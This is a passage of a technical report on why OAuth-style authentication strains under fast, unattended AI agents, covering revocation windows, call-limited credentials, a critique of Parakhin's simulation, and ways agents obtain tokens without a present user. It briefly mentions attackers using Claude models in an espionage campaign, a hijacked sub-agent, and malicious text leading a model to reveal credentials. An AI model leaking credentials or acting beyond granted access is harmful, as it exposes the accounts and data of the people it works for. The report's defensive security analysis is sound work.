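# Why authentication designed for people fails when AI agents act fast and unattended

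## How delegated access works and what it assumes about people

Authentication establishes who is making a request to a computer system, and authorization determines what that party may then do. Engineers designed the common forms of both for people, who log in, approve a request on a screen, work for a while and log out. AI agents now use the same mechanisms. An agent here means a program driven by an AI model that chooses and carries out its own sequence of calls to other systems. It may make hundreds of calls a minute, start other agents, and run unattended, meaning that no person is available to log in, approve a step or notice a fault. Security engineers call the person, program or agent that a system treats as the author of a request the principal of that request.

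Many agents work on accounts that belong to someone else, such as an employee's mailbox or a company's customer records. Programs usually get access to these accounts through OAuth, a standard that lets users authorize an application to act on their account without giving it their password.

### Access without the password

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, issued OAuth 2.0, the version now in general use, in October 2012. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) begins by describing the earlier practice. An application that needed a user's data asked for her password and stored it, typically in clear text. The password gave the application access to far more of the account than it needed. To shut out one application, the user had to change her password, which shut out all the others too, and a break-in at any one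 of them exposed everything the password protected.

Hardt's example of the alternative is a user who wants a printing service to print photographs she keeps on a photo-sharing site. In OAuth, she is the resource owner and the printing service is the client, the term for any application that asks for access. The resource server is the part of the photo site that holds the pictures and accepts or refuses requests for them. The authorization server checks who she is, asks for her decision and issues tokens, which are strings the client presents in place of her password.

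An identity provider is the service that checks who a principal is and issues its tokens. In OAuth, the authorization server issues the tokens, and companies often run it separately from the identity provider. The IETF draft standard *Global Token Revocation* (2026) gives the example of a mobile chat application whose backend acts as both resource server and authorization server, but which may send users to an employer's identity provider to log in.

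*The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), still a draft, combines the amendments made to OAuth since 2012 into one text. It drops several options that proved insecure and makes the code verifier described below, formerly an add-on, nearly compulsory.

### One login, step by step

Before anyone logs in, the printing service registers with the authorization server, receives a public client identifier, and normally records the web address that browsers should return to.

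1. The user asks for prints, and the printing service redirects her browser to the authorization server. The link carries the client identifier, the return address and the scope, a label for the kinds of operation the client wants to perform, such as reading pictures but not deleting them. The client also draws a long random string, the code verifier, keeps it to itself, and puts only a SHA-256 hash of it (a short fingerprint that nobody can run backwards) into the link.
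2. The authorization server authenticates her by password, second factor or any other method, since OAuth leaves that choice open. It then normally shows a consent screen with the name of the client and the scope, and she approves or refuses.
3. If she approves, the authorization server sends her browser back to the printing service with an authorization code. The code works once, and the recommended maximum lifetime is ten minutes.
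4. The printing service sends the code and the code verifier to the authorization server over a direct connection, together with its own credentials if it has any. The server hashes the verifier and compares the result with the fingerprint from the original link. Someone who copied the code out of the browser lacks the verifier and gets nothing.
5. The authorization server replies with an access token, the credential that the client will present with each call. Its lifetime, the time from issue to expiry, is usually minutes to hours; the sample reply in both versions of the standard has 3,600 seconds. The reply may also contain a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that the client can exchange for new access tokens without a new login.
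6. The printing service requests a photograph from the resource server and puts the access token in the header of the request. The resource server checks the token and returns the photograph.
7. An hour later the resource server refuses the expired token. The client presents the refresh token to the authorization server, and only there, and receives a new access token of the same or narrower scope. The user notices none of this.

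Using a code in steps 3 and 4 keeps the access token out of the browser, where other software might read it. This matters because most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for any party that has the string, with no further proof. Hardt and colleagues recommend, but do not require, tying each token to a secret key that the client must prove it has.

When a refresh token expires or the authorization server revokes it, the client can get new tokens under that user's authority only by going back to step 1. OAuth also has a grant that doesn't involve a user, the client credentials grant, in which the client logs in as itself and receives an access token. This grant covers resources that the client controls or that somebody arranged with the authorization server beforehand, so people still arrange the access even though no user logs in.

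### Two ways to check a token

Step 6 reflects a design choice about when to evaluate access rules. In older designs, each resource server checked on every call whether the caller's permissions allowed the request, so it had to keep a copy of the access rules or query a central one each time. In OAuth, as Hardt and colleagues describe it, the authorization server evaluates those rules only when it creates a token. The resource server then only needs to validate the token, either on its own or by asking the issuer.

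A resource server can check a token locally only if the token contains its own terms. Such a token is a signed record, commonly in the JSON Web Token format, that lists the scope, the intended resource server and the expiry time. The resource server verifies the signature, compares the expiry time with its clock and reads the scope. It does this without contacting another machine, so the check is fast and works even when the authorization server is unreachable. The drawback, as Ibrahim and Li (2026) object in *Overlaying Governance*, is that a token's contents are fixed when it is issued and cannot reflect later changes in circumstances. If the user withdraws her approval ten minutes into a token's one-hour life, the signature is still valid and the token has fifty minutes left, so a resource server that relies on those two facts keeps accepting it.

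In token introspection, the resource server sends the token to the authorization server that issued it and asks whether it is still active. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) defines this exchange. The reply must include the field `active`, which is true or false. For an active token, it may also give the scope, client, user and expiry. For an inactive one, it should contain nothing else, not even whether the token expired or was revoked, so that it leaks as little as possible. The token can be a meaningless string that refers to a record only the authorization server holds, and revocation takes effect as soon as that record changes. However, every call to the resource server requires an extra round trip to the authorization server.

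Operators can compromise by storing the reply for a while. Richer allows this but warns that a revoked token may still work while the reply is stored, and suggests that highly sensitive systems store nothing. The resource server must discard a reply once the token's stated expiry has passed. Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013) described two other compromises in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*. The authorization server can issue self-contained tokens with short lifetimes that clients renew often, so that a revocation takes effect at the next renewal. It can also notify resource servers directly when it revokes a token, though no standard for this existed in 2013. They also warned that if an authorization server cannot revoke access tokens, revoking a refresh token leaves the access tokens already issued from it working until they expire.

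The revocation window is the time between withdrawing a credential and the last call a server accepts with it. Its length depends on these design choices, and measured values differ a good deal between products.

### Agents, sub-agents and a running example

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) is a paper for the OpenID Foundation, an industry body for login standards. It counts a system as an agent if it takes actions based on decisions the model makes while running, so a chatbot that only produces text does not qualify. South notes that an agent is simply a client application to the services it calls. In the photo example, the agent takes the printing service's place, and all seven steps apply unchanged.

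A programmer decided in advance which calls the printing service would make, and the user triggered them by pressing a button. An agent instead chooses its calls based on a typed request, a forwarded email thread or a scanned invoice, and has to infer from that material how much the user meant to permit.

Agents also start other agents, called sub-agents, to do parts of their tasks. Ibrahim and Li give the example of a coding agent that works for a developer and hands part of the job to a ticketing agent. The principal behind a request may therefore be a person, an agent that a person authorized, or an agent that another agent started, and a service that receives only a valid token may be unable to tell which.

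The running example in this report is an employee who starts an orchestrating agent in the evening and goes home. The orchestrator splits the work among 20 sub-agents and, for simplicity, makes no calls itself. Each sub-agent makes 15 calls a minute, for a total of 300 a minute, or five a second. These figures are illustrative, not measured. At that rate, the sub-agents can make 18,000 calls in an hour, the lifetime of the sample token above.

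These figures can also be used to compare introspection with local checks. If one resource server receives all the traffic and queries the authorization server on every call, it sends 300 queries a minute. If each sub-agent has its own token and the resource server stores each reply for a minute, the load falls to about 20. Local validation requires no queries. However, a revoked token may still be accepted for up to a minute with stored replies, and until it expires with local checks alone.

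### Six assumptions

Some of the six assumptions about people below appear in the literature on agents, and the others are inferences from particular features of the protocols. The OAuth texts do not list such assumptions.

1. Someone is present to log in and approve.
2. One client uses one session.
3. Few actions fit into the time before a credential expires or someone withdraws it.
4. The holder of a credential does not create further holders.
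5. Unusual behaviour stands out against a human pattern.
6. Access stops mattering when the person leaves.

Researchers disagree about how badly agents strain this design. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of about 80 sources, says that agents have caused identity systems built for people to collapse. Its table of standards, however, rates OAuth 2.0 as a partial fit and rates only SAML, an older standard for carrying a login from one website to another, as a failure. South argues that OAuth 2.1 works well when the user is present and everything happens inside one organisation, but may fall short when agents work while the user is away or when they work across organisations.

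The easiest assumption to find in the text is that a person is present. The code flow runs through the user's browser, and Hardt and colleagues require a client that can send the browser out and receive it back. The resource owner reviews the client, the scope and the lifetime of the access, then decides whether to approve it. Hardt and colleagues also advise authorization servers against approving repeat requests automatically unless the server can be sure that the same client is asking. Otsuka and colleagues summarise this as a presumption of "synchronous human consent", meaning that the person answers while the application waits. The standard is looser than that phrase suggests, because it lets the authorization server establish approval "via other means" than asking the owner, and an extension lets users approve on a separate device. But the ordinary flow still involves a person, as does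 restoring access when a refresh token stops working.

A session is the stretch of activity between a login and a logout. Hardt designed OAuth 2.0 around three kinds of client: an application on a web server that people reach through a browser, a program that runs inside the browser, and one installed on the user's device. All three have a person at a screen. The current draft has the authorization server bind each refresh token to the client that received it. For clients that cannot keep a secret, such as installed applications, a second use of a replaced refresh token can count as a sign of theft, which becomes awkward when many processes share one login. However, the binding is to a client, and the 2012 text of OAuth 2.0 already allows a client to have several components, which should register separately if the authorization server has no better arrangement. Otsuka and colleagues find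 that the session assumption is strictest in SAML, where the login depends on a browser cookie. They add that agents may start and finish in less time than a conventional session lasts, and that anyone can copy an agent, including its credentials, any number of times.

Delegated access limits tokens by time, which assumes that the holder takes few actions. The authorization server states an access token's lifetime in seconds, and the standard reply has no field for a maximum number of calls. Hardt and colleagues want short lifetimes so that a leaked token does less damage. Richer discusses stored replies in terms of how long they last. Lodderstedt and colleagues concede that some servers may learn of a revocation later than others, and ask implementers to keep that delay short. The number of calls a stale credential allows is the call rate multiplied by the time it keeps working, so a time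 limit is a good stand-in for a limit on damage as long as the holder makes few calls per second.

Under the draft, an access token may be shared only among the authorization server, the client that received it and the resource servers for which it is valid. A refresh token must stay between the client and the authorization server. None of the grant types in the core text covers a client passing part of its authority to another client. Otsuka and colleagues call this model single-hop delegation, from one client to one resource server. Extensions go further, among them token exchange, in which a client swaps one token for another that is meant for a different service or a delegate. Ibrahim and Li think a chain of agents would need several tokens nested inside one another, with contents that still could not change after issue. Nothing technical stops an orchestrator from giving the same bearer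 token to all 20 sub-agents, so the rule against sharing depends on the client's developers following it.

Behaviour gets the least attention in the OAuth texts, which mostly leave account monitoring to other systems. The clearest mention is Richer's remark that it may be useful for an authorization server to know the network address a client is calling from, to judge whether the right client is likely to be presenting the token. That makes sense for a client that usually calls from the same place, just as a login from an unfamiliar country makes sense as a warning about a person. Otsuka and colleagues argue that an agent's conduct cannot identify it at all, since the same prompt can lead to materially different actions on successive runs. Their argument does not settle whether somebody can still spot trouble in what an agent does, which needs evidence about actual detection systems.

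Delegated access relies on people leaving, both when they log out or stop working and when they depart from the organisation. Lodderstedt and colleagues designed revocation for when a user logs out, changes identity or uninstalls the application, with the client itself sending the request. They were concerned about abandoned tokens, which stay valid without the user's knowledge. The 2.1 draft permits authorization servers to revoke refresh tokens on logout or a password change, and recommends that refresh tokens expire once a client has been inactive for some time. It mentions a server that extends a refresh token as long as the client uses it at least once every seven days. The evening orchestrator renews its access tokens through the night, so it would never be inactive long enough to lose access under that rule. For people who leave the organisation, South describes SCIM, a protocol that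 links accounts to personnel records and grants, changes or removes access as employees join, move and depart. An agent has no employment record of its own to trigger that removal. South reports experimental work to give agents entries in SCIM, with owners and a formal end, so that an administrator can delete an agent's identity as well as its current credentials.

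## Calculating what a stale credential lets an agent do

Suppose an administrator withdraws the orchestrator's access during the night. The sub-agents keep working until the resource servers stop accepting their tokens:

calls after withdrawal = call rate × revocation window

With local checks, the window can last a full token lifetime if the administrator withdraws access just after the authorization server issues the token. The administrator must also revoke the refresh tokens, or each sub-agent will keep fetching new access tokens and the window will never close.

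The table gives the worst case for the 20 sub-agents and for a person who makes six calls a minute. The last column shows how often the sub-agents, with one token each, must go back to the authorization server.

| Token lifetime | Person, 6 calls a minute | 20 sub-agents, 300 calls a minute | Renewals an hour by the sub-agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 360 | 18,000 | 20 |
| 15 minutes | 90 | 4,500 | 80 |
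| 5 minutes | 30 | 1,500 | 240 |
| 1 minute | 6 | 300 | 1,200 |

A shorter lifetime reduces both counts in proportion, so the sub-agents make 50 times as many calls as the person in every row. Limiting them to the 360 calls that the person can make with a one-hour token would require a 72-second lifetime and 1,000 renewals an hour. Microsoft has tried shorter lifetimes in Entra, its identity provider. According to the security blog Insinuator (2026), it gave them up as a general remedy because they made its services less reliable without removing the risk.

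If access is withdrawn at a random moment, a token is on average halfway through its life, so the average damage is half the worst case, or about 9,000 calls with one-hour tokens. If the sub-agents all started together, their tokens also expire together, and the actual number may be anywhere from zero to 18,000. If they started at different times, it will stay close to 9,000.

The window opens only when somebody withdraws the credential, which for an unattended agent can be long after the trouble began. If the sub-agents go wrong at midnight and the employee notices at 8 a.m., the sub-agents have already made 144,000 calls on valid tokens. A different token lifetime would not change that number, because the authorization server keeps renewing the tokens until somebody withdraws the credential.

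### Measured call rates

Six calls a minute is a reasonable pace for a busy person. In *A Stolen Token Is Useless. A Stale One Still Works*, the essay on revocation that is the subject of Lane (2026), the security writer Michał Piszczek assumes a person takes two or three meaningful actions in 30 seconds, or four to six a minute.

The agents' pace needs more checking, because a single agent is often no faster than that. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 430,000 tool calls that coding agents made for 43 developers in their daily work. A tool call is one use of an outside function, such as reading a file or running a command. On average, an agent made 10.8 tool calls to answer a request and took 4.3 minutes, or 2.5 calls a minute. The pace within a request is very uneven. The 4% of calls that ran for more than a minute took up 85% of the tool time. In a typical step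 the model writes for about five seconds and the tool answers in a fraction of a second, so a run of typical steps produces a dozen or more calls a minute. Each sub-agent in the running example makes 15 calls a minute, which is close to that pace and six times the average.

Agents gain more from not having to wait for anybody. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026) analyses Microsoft's records of a research agent that made 17 million model calls in eight days. The median gap between calls was 7.5 seconds while the agent worked on its own and 125 seconds when the next call had to wait for the user. In production traces of coding agents, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found that the agent started 87% of model calls itself. An unattended agent has no user to wait for, so it can keep up the faster pace throughout the task.

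Agents also make more calls when many work at once. *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the coding company Cursor let a group of agents build a web browser for a week without human help. Lin, who worked on the system, writes in *Towards self-driving codebases* that the agents made 10 million tool calls that week, or about 990 a minute. Most of Cursor's runs peaked at several hundred agents, so each agent probably made two to five calls a minute, similar to the rates Zhu and colleagues recorded. It would take 120 agents working at their average rate of 2.5 to reach the 300 calls a minute in the running example.

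Tool calls only roughly approximate calls that present a token. Counting them can overstate token use, because much of the Cursor agents' work was editing and compiling files on one large shared machine, which needs no access to anyone's account. It can also understate token use, because one tool call may start a script that sends thousands of requests with the same token. The closest figure for requests to other people's systems comes from Anthropic's account of a 2025 espionage campaign in which attackers used its Claude models. At the peak, the AI made thousands of requests, often several per second. The example's five calls a second are therefore realistic for a large group of agents, or for a few that write scripts, but high for 20 ordinary coding agents.

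### Four ways to close the window

An access token is in effect a stored copy of an earlier decision by the authorization server. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, points out that processor designers have long dealt with stale copies. Each processor core keeps its own copies of data from main memory, so when one core changes a value, the others may keep reading the old one. Designers control this with cache coherence protocols, which determine when a core must drop or refresh its copy.

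Parakhin, an engineer at the identity company Okta, matches the four states of a common protocol of this kind to four conditions of a credential: the holder may delegate it, one agent alone holds it, several agents share it, or it is invalid. He checked the match by listing the possible transitions one by one, but has no machine-checked proof. His limits on damage come from multiplying rates by delays, so they don't depend on the match. The analogy is more useful for suggesting strategies than for calculating those limits.

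He compares four of them, using *v* for the number of calls an agent makes per unit of time.

- **Pushing the withdrawal.** The authority notifies every holder at once. The agent can make at most *v* × network delay further calls.
- **Checking at intervals.** The agent's credential is good until the next check with the authority. The limit is *v* × (network delay + check interval).
- **Waiting for expiry.** Nobody is notified, and the limit is *v* × lifetime.
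- **Limiting the number of calls.** The credential is good for *n* calls, after which the agent must renew it. The limit is *n*.

In the running example, with an assumed network delay of two seconds, pushing allows 10 further calls, checking every minute allows 310, and waiting for one-hour tokens to expire allows 18,000. A limit of 50 calls per credential allows 1,000, because each of the 20 sub-agents has its own credential. Pushing allows the fewest calls here, but it depends on reaching every holder. Parakhin warns that a single offline agent can make the process hang or leave access open.

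South had already proposed credentials with a fixed number of calls, arguing that expiry times suit fast agents badly. Parakhin gives a short proof that the damage doesn't depend on speed. Suppose the authority withdraws the credential when the agent has used *k* of its *n* calls. The agent can make *n* − *k* more calls, which is at most *n*. It must then ask the authority for a new credential, and the authority refuses because it has recorded the withdrawal. An agent that works ten times as fast is refused ten times as soon, but makes no more calls before then.

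A rate limit of 50 calls a minute slows an agent down but leaves its credential valid, so the agent can still make 3,000 calls in an hour. An operation-limited credential capped at 50 calls stops working after the 50th, however slowly the agent makes them.

### When a call limit helps

For an agent that makes calls at a steady pace, limiting the number of calls per credential has the same effect as shortening the credential's lifetime. Each sub-agent makes 15 calls a minute, so a 50-call limit is equivalent to a token lifetime of 200 seconds. Compared with five-minute tokens, either limit cuts the worst case by a third, from 1,500 calls to 1,000, and raises the number of renewals by half, from 240 to 360 an hour.

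If an attacker takes over one sub-agent and uses it to make 100 calls a second, a five-minute token allows 30,000 calls, while a 50-call credential still allows only 50. An operator who sets a token's lifetime therefore has to guess how fast the agent might someday make calls.

Parakhin's recommendation is narrower than his title suggests. He advises against time-limited credentials for systems that make more than about ten calls a second. The 20 sub-agents together make five calls a second, or a quarter of a call each. His comparison also assumes a fast person, who makes about one request a second. At that rate, the sub-agents together are five times as fast as a person, compared with 50 times in the table above.

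Call limits work less well for slow agents. A sub-agent that makes one call a day could hold a 50-call credential for seven weeks, so an operator would also want an expiry time, or a rule that the credential lapses when the parent agent stops sending a regular signal.

Renewals also add overhead, which Parakhin estimates as the time one renewal takes divided by the call limit *n*. If a renewal takes one unit of his simulated time, the overhead is 2% at a limit of 50 calls and 10% at a limit of 10. At a limit of one, the agent contacts the authority for every call, which adds about as much overhead as having the resource server introspect the token each time.

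### The simulation

Parakhin tested the four strategies in a simulation that advances in ticks, units of time that can stand for any real duration. In each tick, the agents make their calls, and the program counts those that use a credential the authority has already withdrawn. The authority then processes withdrawals according to the strategy under test. Parakhin ran each strategy ten times in each of three scenarios, with a different seed (a starting number for the random choices) each time, for 120 runs in all.

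The banking scenario has ten agents and a three-level delegation chain. Each agent has a 50% chance of making a call in any tick, and the authority withdraws access at tick 100. In the customer-records scenario, a single sales agent makes exactly 100 calls per tick and loses its access at the start. The anomaly scenario has five agents. At tick 50 the behaviour changes to bursts of 12 calls per tick, a scoring system lowers the agent's trust score, and the authority automatically withdraws the credential once the score falls below a threshold.

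| Average unauthorised calls | Banking | Customer records | Anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing the withdrawal | 14.9 | 500 | 108 |
| Checking at intervals | 35.3 | 2,400 | 10.8 |
| Waiting for expiry | 29.9 | 6,000 | 2,950.8 |
| Limiting the number of calls | 32.3 | 50 | 16 |

The customer-records column contains Parakhin's main result, a 120-fold reduction from using a call limit instead of expiry. All ten runs gave identical numbers, and he takes this as confirmation that his formulas are exact. This is weak evidence because the agent's speed is constant and the delay, the lifetime and the call limit are settings in the program, so 100 calls per tick for 60 ticks could only come to 6,000. The 120-fold ratio is one setting divided by another, and a lifetime of 120 ticks would have doubled it. The runs show that the program carries out the formulas correctly, but they don't measure how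 long withdrawal takes in a real system or how real agents behave.

One of the "exact" matches also depends on an inconsistent network delay. The scenario has a delay of five ticks and a check every 23 ticks, so the formula for checking at intervals gives 100 × (5 + 23) = 2,800. Parakhin's comparison uses a delay of one tick for this strategy, which gives 2,400, the number the program produced. The formula still holds as an upper limit, but it isn't exact.

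The case for call limits is weaker in the banking scenario, where the limit did slightly worse than expiry. That is because the settings gave both strategies the same worst case. An agent that makes a call every second tick takes 120 ticks to use up its 60 calls, and the tokens also lasted 120 ticks. The call limit's results also varied the most, with a standard deviation of 13 calls against about 3 for the others. Expiry did well partly because the withdrawal happened to come only 20 ticks before the tokens ran out.

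In the anomaly scenario, checking at intervals worked better than every other strategy, including the call limit. The agents checked every ten ticks, and the next check happened to come about two ticks after the withdrawal, while the pushed notice took ten ticks to arrive. Parakhin concludes that no ranking of the strategies holds across all settings, and he recommends the call limit as a backstop. The expiry figure in this scenario is too low because the tokens lasted 3,000 ticks and the simulation stopped after 300, before any could expire. At 12 calls per tick, a full run would have produced about 35,000 unauthorised calls.

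Parakhin acknowledges that he simulated at most ten agents and three levels of delegation, with no network failures, and leaves tests with 100 or more agents to later work.

### Keeping the count

The proof assumes that the calls are counted correctly. A signed token cannot keep the count because its contents never change. In Parakhin's published algorithm, each simulated agent keeps its own counter and asks for renewal when the counter reaches zero. This works for an honest agent, but one under an attacker's control could ignore its counter, so in practice the resource servers have to count the calls and refuse the 51st.

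This is easy with one resource server. With several, the operator has three options, each with a drawback. If four servers count separately, each accepts 50 calls, so one credential allows 200. The 20 sub-agents can then make 4,000 calls in total, more than the 1,500 that five-minute tokens allow with no counting. If the servers share one counter, they must update it on every call, which brings back the round trip that local checks were meant to avoid. The operator can also divide the 50 calls among the servers in advance, 12 or 13 to each. This keeps the total at 50, but an agent that mostly uses one server has to renew after about a dozen calls.

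The same multiplication happens if an agent can hold several credentials at once. Parakhin states the limit for each capability, or permission, that an agent holds, and notes that the total across a chain of agents can be larger. An operator who wants to limit the whole job has to keep a single count for it, or restrict how many credentials the orchestrator can obtain for its sub-agents.

### Weighing calls by the harm they do

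Counting calls treats them all as equally harmful. Reading 18,000 calendar entries may do no damage, while a single call can delete a database or send a confidential file to a stranger. Parakhin accepts that an attacker could pick the 50 most harmful calls available and describes this as an open problem. The comparison with processors doesn't address it, because a processor core doesn't choose which stale value to read in order to cause damage. He also notes that an agent keeps everything it has already read after its credential is withdrawn.

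Piszczek's measure, which he calls revocation exposure, tries to take harm into account. As Lane reports it, the formula is

revocation exposure = revocation completion time × accepted action rate × average irreversible impact

The completion time runs from the decision to withdraw until the last path that the operator has promised to cover can no longer use the authority. This is stricter than a token's lifetime because it also covers things such as open connections and queued jobs. Piszczek's project page on GitLab uses the same name for the window itself, which is a length of time, so readers should check which one a figure refers to.

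Piszczek advises dropping the formula's last term when nobody can estimate impact honestly, and reporting the number of actions at risk instead. That leaves the formula at the start of this section. In his example, an agent with 100 accepted actions a second and a 15-minute token can take 90,000 actions before the token expires.

The harm an agent could do with a stale credential is difficult to estimate, partly because different harms have no common unit. A wrong payment has a price, but people would not all agree on one for a leaked medical record or an email to the wrong customer. It is also unclear which actions count as irreversible. A request to read a file changes nothing on the server, but nobody can undo the disclosure if the reader was an attacker.

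Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that 0.8% of 998,481 tool calls from customer traffic appeared to be irreversible, as classified by Claude. At that rate, the agent in the running example would take 144 irreversible actions in the 18,000 calls that a one-hour token allows, and a person would take about three in 360 calls. But nearly half of the classified calls came from software engineering, where people can usually undo a mistake, and Claude could not always tell a real action from a test. Claude also rated the risk of each call from 1 to 10. Anthropic describes these scores as useful for comparing actions but not as precise measurements, so multiplying them by a number of calls would give a figure with no clear meaning.

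A more basic problem is that the average depends on the calls the agent makes after the withdrawal, which nobody knows in advance. Past traffic is a fair guide if the agent is continuing a task the employee has cancelled. But if someone has taken control of the agent, its next 50 calls may all be irreversible, and the 0.8% from ordinary use is no guide.

An operator can base the calculation on the worst call the credential permits instead of the average call. If a token allows payments of up to 100 euros each, 50 calls can cost at most 5,000 euros and 18,000 calls at most 1.8 million. If it allows payments of any size, limiting the number of calls does not limit the loss.

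## Getting access when nobody is present to log in or approve

The sub-agents need tokens before they can make their 300 calls a minute, and in the ordinary OAuth flow somebody has to be at a browser to get them. Before she goes home, the employee can log in to every service she expects the job to need. The sub-agents then run until one of them needs access she did not arrange.

### Where an unattended run stops

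Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to tools and data. The agent's software acts as the MCP client, and the tool's provider runs an MCP server, which OAuth calls a resource server. According to OpenAI's *Authentication* guide, when ChatGPT calls such a server without a token, the server refuses and returns a pointer to its authorization server, and ChatGPT opens a login page and then a consent screen. If a sub-agent first calls a new service at 11 p.m., nobody sees that page. The employee may never have heard of the service, because, as South points out, agents can look up unfamiliar tools in public registries while they work.

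The login may also require a second factor. A commentary in SC Media lists one-time codes and password-reset links among the steps that assume a person is at the screen. An operator could let the agent read or generate the codes itself, but the second factor would then show only that the agent holds a second secret.

Some services require a fresh login before a sensitive action, such as changing a supplier's bank details, even if the caller's token is still valid. This check, known as step-up authentication, guards against someone else using a laptop that the account holder left unlocked. It therefore requires proof that the account holder is present, which a sub-agent cannot give.

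A valid token can also be too narrow. Suppose a sub-agent has permission to read files but finds that it must also write one. The server rejects the call and names the missing scope, and the client sends the user back to the authorization server to approve it. OpenAI recommends that authorization servers accept a hint about the user's earlier login so that she doesn't have to log in from scratch, but she still has to approve the new scope.

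Prompts can also come from the agent's own software. *Machine-to-machine (M2M) MCP authentication with the client credentials grant*, a guide by the API company Zuplo, has an example built with Anthropic's toolkit for writing agents. There, any tool the developer did not list in advance triggers a permission prompt, and a run without a user never gets past the prompt.

The ways round these stops differ mainly in whom the token identifies and whether somebody has to be reachable during the run.

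| Way of getting access | Whom the token identifies | Person needed during the run |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own token | The user, sometimes the application | No |
| An account for the agent | The agent | No |
| A delegated token | The user and the agent | No, within what she approved |
| Approval by the employer's identity provider | The user and the application | No, for services on the approved list |
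| Approval on the user's phone | As in the ordinary flow | Yes |

### Using the employee's own token

The easiest methods are to let the orchestrator work inside the employee's session or to paste in a personal access token, a string she can generate on a service for her own scripts. ZITADEL's *AI Agent Identity*, an essay by the identity software company's founder, calls the pasted token the most common arrangement in practice but gives no figures.

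The job then runs through the night, and every service treats it as the employee. If a sub-agent deletes a folder at 3 a.m., the log shows that she deleted it. South calls this impersonation. Kalyanasundaram, in *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents*, adds that the agent gets all of her permissions, even for a narrow task, and that the service cannot limit the agent's access without also limiting hers.

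ZITADEL gives the example of an agent connected to a company's Google Drive. If an employee grants it read-only access, it can read every file she can open, including those in folders that colleagues shared with her years ago and she has forgotten. Google also offers a scope limited to files that she picks or the application created, but no scope limited to specific folders.

The token may contain an identifier for the application that requested it, so services can sometimes tell that software was involved. But all 20 sub-agents would share this identifier, and according to ZITADEL, most services do not log it.

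A company can also give the agent one key for everybody. Anthropic is testing an option in which an administrator enters a key once and Claude sends it with every call from anyone in the organisation. Because all users share the key, Anthropic tells developers not to use it to identify the user, and the record doesn't show which employee or agent made the call.

### Giving the agent its own account

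With the client credentials grant, the agent logs in as itself, once the operator has registered it with the authorization server. Model Context Protocol's *OAuth Client Credentials* describes two ways for the agent to prove its identity. It can send a client secret, which works like a password, or sign a short statement with a private key. The statement names the agent as both issuer and subject, names the authorization server as the intended reader, and includes an expiry time. The server checks the signature against the public key on file and returns an access token, with no browser involved. The protocol's maintainers prefer the signed statement because the key never leaves the agent, whereas a thief with the secret can log in unnoticed until somebody replaces it.

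According to *Support OAuth client credentials flow in authorization* (McAdams, 2025), MCP's original authorization specification mentioned this grant, but later revisions dropped it, which left no agreed method for cases with no user. McAdams proposed bringing it back in July 2025. The maintainers have since marked his proposal as final, but Zuplo still listed the resulting extension as a draft when it checked on 29 July 2026.

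Few people can use it yet. Model Context Protocol's *Extension Support Matrix* covered 11 client applications in July 2026, and none of them supported client credentials. Volunteers maintain that list, and it can lag. It showed only Archestra.AI supporting the enterprise extension described below, although the protocol's maintainers had announced in June, in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, that Claude and Visual Studio Code supported it. On client credentials, however, Anthropic's and OpenAI's documentation matches the list. Anthropic does not support the grant in Claude. It will store a client identifier and secret for a particular server, but uses them only for users who have been through the consent screen. OpenAI rules out client credentials, service accounts and custom API keys for ChatGPT.

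Developers who write their own agents or orchestrators can use this method today, but employees who run the job inside Claude or ChatGPT cannot. The official MCP toolkits for TypeScript and Python include the grant, and with other toolkits a developer can request the token separately and put it in the header of each call.

When an agent logs in as itself, its requests no longer identify the person it is working for. In Zuplo's example, the token's subject field names the caller as "my-service". If the agent is working for an employee who may see only her own region's customers, the server can't apply that rule to a request from "my-service". An agent that serves many people needs an account with enough access for all of them, and the operator has to trust the agent to keep their data apart. The SC Media commentary warns that an agent with too many permissions can show one customer's data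 to another.

The link matters less for a job with a fixed purpose. In the Google Drive case, an administrator can create a Google account for the agent and share only three folders with it, with an expiry date. Google then enforces that limit, which it cannot do under the employee's broad grant. However, Google does not record who asked for the work or restrict the access to one task.

Kalyanasundaram objects that service accounts, the usual name for accounts that belong to programs, have no designated owner, no expiry and no link to a responsible party. He cites an industry report that companies have about 144 non-human identities for every human one, and that most of the non-human identities have more privileges than they need. ZITADEL accepts a service account as long as it belongs to only one agent and somebody records who authorized it. Kalyanasundaram similarly asks for a unique identity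 and a liable owner for every agent. An operator can meet both conditions, but the client credentials grant does not enforce either.

### Naming both the user and the agent

A delegated token identifies both the employee and the agent. She logs in and approves the access while she is at her desk. The agent later presents her token and its own credential to the authorization server, which uses token exchange to issue a new token with her in the subject field (`sub`) and the agent in an actor field (`act`). The exchange doesn't need a browser, so it can happen at any hour. The service can check that she is allowed to open a file, apply a stricter rule because an agent is making the request, and record both names in its log. Kalyanasundaram also requires that delegation only narrow authority, so the agent can never do more than she could.

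Few systems support the whole chain. The token exchange standard dates from January 2020, and ZITADEL reports that almost nobody routes agents through it. Naming an actor and narrowing the permissions are both optional under the standard, so the authorization server's policy has to require them, and the resource servers have to read and log the actor field. ZITADEL acknowledges that its own product supports the exchange but records it as "User impersonated" and does not record what the agent does with the token afterwards.

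*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), an IETF draft by engineers from Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI, Okta and other companies, proposes a similar design. Each agent gets exactly one identifier, and the services it calls keep the user's identity for their access decisions and audit records. The draft also requires that the language model never have access to the credentials, because malicious text could cause it to reveal them. Instead, the surrounding software holds the token and attaches it to the calls. The draft is an individual proposal for guidance, and the IETF has not adopted it as a standard.

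A delegated token also works poorly when several people see the results. South describes a chief financial officer who has an agent answer questions in a chat channel. The agent is allowed to read salary data because the officer is, and it can then post the figures for the whole channel to see. The token passes every check because it contains no information about who will read the answer.

### Approval in advance by the employer

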